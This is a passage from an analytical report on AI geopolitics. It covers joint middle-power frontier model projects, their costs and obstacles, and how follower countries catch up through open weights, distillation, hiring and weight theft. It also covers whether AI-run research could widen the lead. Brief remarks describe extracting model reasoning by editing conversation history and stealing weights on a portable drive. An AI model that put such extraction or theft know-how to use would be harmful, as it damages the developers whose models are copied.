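| Japan | About ¥1 trillion over five years for domestic models | 6.5 |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing | 1.4 |
| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit | 0.7 |
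| South Korea | 530 billion won for the national model contest | 0.4 |
| Australia | No comparable figure | – |
| Total | | 20.4 |

This is about 4% of Leicht's $500 billion. It excludes existing supercomputers and EU countries' separate programmes, but five times as much public money would still cover only a fifth of the cost.

Spread over four years, the missing $480 billion comes to $120 billion a year. The six members have a combined GDP of roughly $35 trillion, so each would have to contribute about 0.34% of its GDP a year. If only the EU, Canada and Australia took part, with a combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion, the share would be about 0.5%. For comparison, the EU's entire budget is about 1% of its members' income.

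Governments have found such sums in emergencies, but in Reed's interview even Leicht doubts that any treasury would agree. The project would have no clear customers at first, and the United States could obstruct it.

The announced $20 billion would, however, be enough for a near-frontier model at 2026 prices if governments gave all of it to one developer instead of dividing it among many sites and companies. Spread over four years, it is about $5 billion a year, which falls within the cost range given earlier.

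### Sharing American infrastructure

A cheaper option is to help the United States build data centres in return for influence and access. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose a loose coalition in which allies contribute sites, electricity and capital. The US government could give members preferential access to advanced chips. Hosts would gain some leverage because they could threaten to take the data centres offline. But the models would still belong to American companies, so the coalition would not increase the number of countries building frontier models.

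iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the G7's leaders have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. Leicht also prefers access deals to his own moonshot, as long as the United States remains reasonably reliable.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that countries share only the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, and build their own applications. The shared work would concentrate on robots and industrial systems in places such as hospitals and power grids, where customers care who controls the technology. Brookings expects even this to cost several hundred billion dollars. It suggests that governments promise to buy the results, since EU public authorities already spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services.

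Chatham House describes four options for middle powers. They can specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share resources with each other, or hedge by using several suppliers. It expects sharing to give the EU more bargaining power but not a leading frontier model. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help organise such cooperation.

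### Airbus and CERN

Airbus shows that European governments can build a successful competitor to American companies, but it took decades. France and West Germany launched the project in 1969, and its first aircraft entered service in 1974. Airbus didn't deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. American trade officials estimated that European governments provided about $18 billion in subsidised financing over nearly four decades. That is less than a twentieth of Leicht's total, before adjusting for inflation.

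Some of the Airbus history is encouraging. The project survived Britain's departure in 1969, and Britain rejoined ten years later. The first Airbus also flew on American engines, much as a joint AI project would run on American chips. But a frontier model is overtaken within months, whereas Airbus could sell the same aircraft for decades.

Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that never produced a serious competitor to American cloud companies. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers who had ordered them, while Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital.

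CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a better example of countries sharing a large machine. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and by 1959 it had built an accelerator that was briefly the world's most powerful. Its Large Hadron Collider took 14 years from approval to first operation. CERN's budget is a little over 1 billion Swiss francs a year, and Leicht's project would cost about 80 times that. CERN also publishes its results and has no commercial rival to overtake it if it runs a year late.

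### Chips, people, sites and speed

The most serious obstacle is getting American permission to buy chips. Nvidia could supply the project's 3 million chips over four years, since they would have less than a third of the computing power it is producing in 2026 alone, but the US government could block the sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines and other supplies. He hopes that Nvidia would then persuade Washington to allow the sales. Brookings warns that using the supply chain this way would invite the confrontation that members want to avoid.

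The threat would also be weaker without South Korea, which makes most of the high-bandwidth memory. Withholding new ASML machines would reduce American chip supplies only gradually, because existing factories would keep running. But Washington could stop exports to the project immediately.

The US government may object to the alliance itself. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. According to Brookings, the draft rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft targeted a Chinese organisation, but its wording could also cover a middle-power AI project. It isn't known whether the department sent the letter.

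Recruitment may be easier to solve with money. Abecassis and colleagues cite a claim that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in third countries. The count uses Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning", a label that researchers choose for themselves, so it may miss some leading people. Leicht cares more about hiring from frontier companies, whose staff know unpublished methods. Such hires may become less useful as companies split their research among teams that know little about each other's work. The project would also need American coding agents until it had its own, and their makers could refuse to sell them.

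When choosing sites, members would have to decide whether to put speed ahead of national benefit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that grid connections can take up to ten years in the Netherlands and seven in Germany, compared with under three in Italy. On-site gas turbines can save a year or more. If members chose speed, they would build in the few countries where sites can get power soonest, but the others might then be reluctant to pay. Brookings notes that EU countries already compete to host shared computing centres, and suggests deciding major spending by supermajority so that no single country can block it.

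The European Commission's plan for gigafactories shows how slow joint decisions can be. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them, and the first chips arrived at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its call for bids. The Commission opened the call in July 2026, and the first sites should start operating around mid-2028.

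### What governments had committed by December 2026

The newest joint commitment is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the non-profit laboratory will combine public computing time with €800 million of private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at over €1 billion and its expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

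EFAI is far too small to build a frontier model by current methods. The private pledges come to €160 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on computing in two days. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that the laboratory will have 100 million chip-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips running all the time. That is nearly three times as many chips as Mistral used to train Large 4. EFAI could still matter if one of the new kinds of AI it plans to study, such as models of the physical world, needed much less compute.

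Governments would provide up to €10 billion for the gigafactories and hope to attract €20 billion from companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). But only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

Governments have found it easier to agree on rules than to build a model together. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

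### One country or many?

A joint frontier model would add one builder to the count. Leicht's smaller coalition contains 29 countries (the 27 EU members, Canada and Australia), and the larger one contains 32. Counting every member would make one model look like 29 or 32 new builders, though perhaps none of them could build the next model if the project broke up.

Under this report's jurisdiction rule, the model would count toward the country where the company is based, with a note that other countries share control. If every member received the weights, all would have secure access to the model until it became outdated. A member would count separately only if it could train a successor with its own chips and staff, which Leicht's rules against withdrawing resources would make harder.

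## Will capability spread through copying, or will AI-run research pull the leaders ahead?

Copying has helped Chinese developers stay within months of the American leaders, but it hasn't let any country catch up. AI systems that do AI research could widen the gap, because the leaders have the best models and the most chips for experiments. Most of the evidence for this comes from inside American companies, so it's unclear how much the gap between countries will change.

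### What followers can copy

| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A model it can run and train further | The training data and code, and the means to build a successor |
| Published methods | Ideas that others have already tested | Unpublished methods, and practice in using them at full scale |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers, sometimes with its reasoning | The stronger model's weights, and knowledge of how it was made |
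| Hiring | Unpublished methods and practical judgement | Chips, and news of what the old employer discovers next |
| Theft | Weights or training code, possibly before release | Chips, and the next model |

A country that downloads a strong model can use it but doesn't gain the ability to make the next one. It can still improve the model with its own reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3. Starting from downloaded weights could save the country the cost of pretraining, but it would need someone abroad to keep releasing new models.

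Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). There doesn't appear to be a later average. In the September scores, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, was about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 trailed by 4.4 months when it came out, so the gap had not clearly grown.

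Chinese companies may be releasing fewer model weights. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus but hasn't released their weights. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. However, Z.ai released GLM-5 with no restrictions on use, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K2.6 after restricting the use of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. If other Chinese companies followed Alibaba, countries with no strong developer of their own would lose the most.

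Published methods seem to account for only part of the progress in efficiency. Patel and Han ran small experiments with public recipes and datasets and found much smaller yearly gains than the sixfold gain Ho and colleagues estimated.

But followers have become more efficient much faster than that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least training compute used to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, the earlier lag formula puts a developer with a twenty-third of the leader's compute 9 to 14 months behind, instead of 21. Distillation may explain some of the speed, because a model's compute total leaves out the compute another company used to train the model it learned from.

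People who change employers can pass on unpublished methods. Wu Yonghui, a former Google research executive, took over ByteDance's AI research in 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent the same year. But one person usually knows only part of how a company builds its models, and that knowledge goes out of date.

Stealing a model's weights could transfer much more capability at once. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, so it would fit on a portable drive. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. There appears to be no public case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights. A country that did so would have a frontier model for a few months, then have to steal another or build its own.

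### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the strongest accusation in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, they call distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, often through resellers that hide the user's identity.

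That is a small amount of text. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.03% of the pretraining data for Meituan's LongCat-2.0, and would cost $250,000 at the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6's output. But a model can learn far more per token from a stronger model's worked solutions than from ordinary web pages, so the volume of text is a poor measure of how much the companies gained.

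The agencies don't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation, and some details in their account are hard to reconcile. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could only have used it for later models.

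They also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the US government's order in June, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3. That was long enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, but not to build K3 around them. According to KIberblick, The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in K3's development.

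China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

By mid-October, the US government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Most of the action came from American developers. Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that can help extract a model's reasoning. The security agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the stolen data less useful.

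The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, is probably the best evidence of how much distillation matters. An insider cited by The Business Times partly blamed the new defences against distillation. If the release slips into the first quarter of 2027, it will be two to four months late, which is large compared with the seven months by which Z.ai trailed in June. But the new limits on renting chips abroad would also have caused some of that delay. Z.ai could still release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November.

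Moonshot reportedly began using Google's and Meta's models for distillation, or training on another model's outputs, after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A follower therefore needs only one American company with weak defences to keep distilling, though it may learn less from models that score no higher than its own. Google's and Meta's models scored no higher than Moonshot's in September.

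### How AI-run research could favour the leader

A developer can use its best model to write code, design experiments and interpret the results. If that speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and is better at research too, so the one after that can arrive sooner still. People call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement.

The leader has two advantages in such a loop. It can use new models before anyone else, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch. It also has more chips to run experiments and the AI researchers that design them. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute therefore turns into a lead in algorithms, and eventually into a durable lead in AI.

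American companies seem to be getting more work out of their researchers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Anthropic said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. But writing code is only part of research, and companies can't turn all the extra code into better models.

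### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. This loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, after February 2026. If the faster rate lasted nine months, OpenAI's loss fell by about as much in that time as it would have in five years at the old rate.

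AI-run research could explain the rapid fall in loss, but gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. It also had spare computing power, which let it train several larger models in quick succession. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up that backlog of research.

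The drop in loss also hasn't come with a similar jump in measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI and another index stayed on trend. METR tentatively attributes this to some models making better use of long answers than others. Pretraining loss can't measure that difference, and as Kaplan points out, it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

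None of this measures a gap between countries. OpenAI's data cover one company and wouldn't show an equally sharp drop at a Chinese developer.

### Can AI models choose good experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of research, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The researchers gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model or expert had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and described experiments to the same AI coding agent, which ran them and reported the results.

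The main result is a compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the best expert and the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so on a typical task it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But Opus 5.5's final results were only 14% better than the experts', and improvement in the quality of final results has not sped up in the same way. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions and found none that introduced a truly new component, though the experts didn't invent anything either.

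Real research is harder in other ways. The models had a reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half. They also chose the problems for the models, whereas a research team has to choose its own.

They tested only three Chinese models, too few to measure a national gap. Kimi K3 had a multiplier of 0.45, close to the 0.50 of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did somewhat better, at 0.59. The margins of error are wide, and Kimi K3.1 Pro wasn't tested.

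### The same lag can mean a bigger gap

Suppose a follower stays seven months behind while the leader's progress triples from 14 to 42 ECI points a year. The capability gap then grows from about 8 points to about 25. On a benchmark where the leader is expected to score 50%, the follower's expected score would drop from 16% to less than 1%, using the earlier example's made-up slope of 0.2.

TasteVal shows something like this on a smaller scale. When the multiplier doubled every 14 months, a follower seven months behind meant the leader's multiplier was 1.4 times as large. The multiplier now doubles every three months, so the same lag makes the leader's five times as large, which is about the ratio between Opus 5.5's multiplier and Kimi K3's.

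But the lag might not stay at seven months. If progress tripled because of new methods that followers could use immediately, the earlier formula implies that the gap would stay at 8 points and the lag would shrink to a little over two months, which would put China at the frontier under the three-month threshold. If the leaders kept the new methods secret, the lag could stay the same or grow. The effect of AI-run research on the gaps between countries therefore depends heavily on how quickly followers get the new methods.

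### Why the leaders might not pull away

The record so far suggests that big speed-ups spread between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025, and the company then caught up with OpenAI. Both may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. But both are American companies with similar resources, and a Chinese company with fewer chips might take longer.

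Followers can also automate their own research. A Chinese developer can use its own models, which would have been among the world's best at TasteVal's tasks a few months earlier. Mistral or a Korean company can buy access to Claude Opus 5.5 and have as good an AI researcher as any of Anthropic's other customers, unless the US government or Anthropic cuts off access. Those companies couldn't use Anthropic's unreleased models, though.

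A shortage of chips would limit everyone, because even a model that chooses experiments better still has to run them, and the largest experiments can take weeks. This makes a runaway acceleration less likely, but it doesn't help followers much, because they have fewer chips. If a leader has ten times as many chips for experiments as a follower, and its models choose experiments twice as well, it could learn as much as the follower would with 20 times the computing power the follower has now.

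It's also unclear whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn describe an economic model by METR's Tom Cunningham and colleagues in which the loop sustains itself only if each extra ECI point increases research effort by about 15%. Cunningham's team estimated an increase of only about 9%, without counting the models' skill at choosing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added that skill, the loop could sustain itself under most of the team's assumptions, but only in a company where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people.

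If a third of the research budget still went to people, the feedback loop could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30%. Anthropic spent more on research computing than on staff in 2025, so it is probably above that level. AI can still speed up Anthropic's research even if the loop does not sustain itself.

The leaders might also slow down on purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki conceding that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". If American companies stopped for seven months and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the gap would close. But Chinese companies would probably slow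 down too, because they would have no new American models to learn from.

### What AI 2027 assumes about China

The best-known scenario of AI-run research is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates more and more of its research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. China then concentrates its chips and researchers in one national project and steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. By that autumn, the American lead is only about two months.

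The starting point has held up well. Epoch AI puts about 10% of AI compute in China, and the ECI lag averaged 6.3 months from January to September 2026. The rest depends on assumptions that are harder to test, especially the theft. Without it, a Chinese project with so much less compute would probably fall further behind as OpenBrain's research sped up. At that stage, even a two-month lag is a large gap, because the AI systems make months of ordinary progress in weeks.

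Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project have since built the AI Futures Model, which simulates how fast AI research could speed up. It covers progress at the leading developer and doesn't forecast a gap between countries. With Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, the median date for superintelligence is mid-2030. When Jaffe and Sherburn used the faster improvement from TasteVal, the date moved to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that skills they didn't measure improve just as quickly.

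In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He compares the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. The tasks in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as the ones models were completing at either company. Real work is messier than the tests behind those forecasts, and Naam finds that the difference is growing.

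Experts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of the problems on a hard coding test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that level almost immediately, although a reader noted that this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

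For China, the timing may matter as much as the speed. If AI takes over most AI research before 2030, Chinese developers will still be short of chips and the American advantage in compute will be large. If this happens in the mid-2030s, China may have its own advanced chipmaking machines and far more memory chips, and could run a similar research effort.
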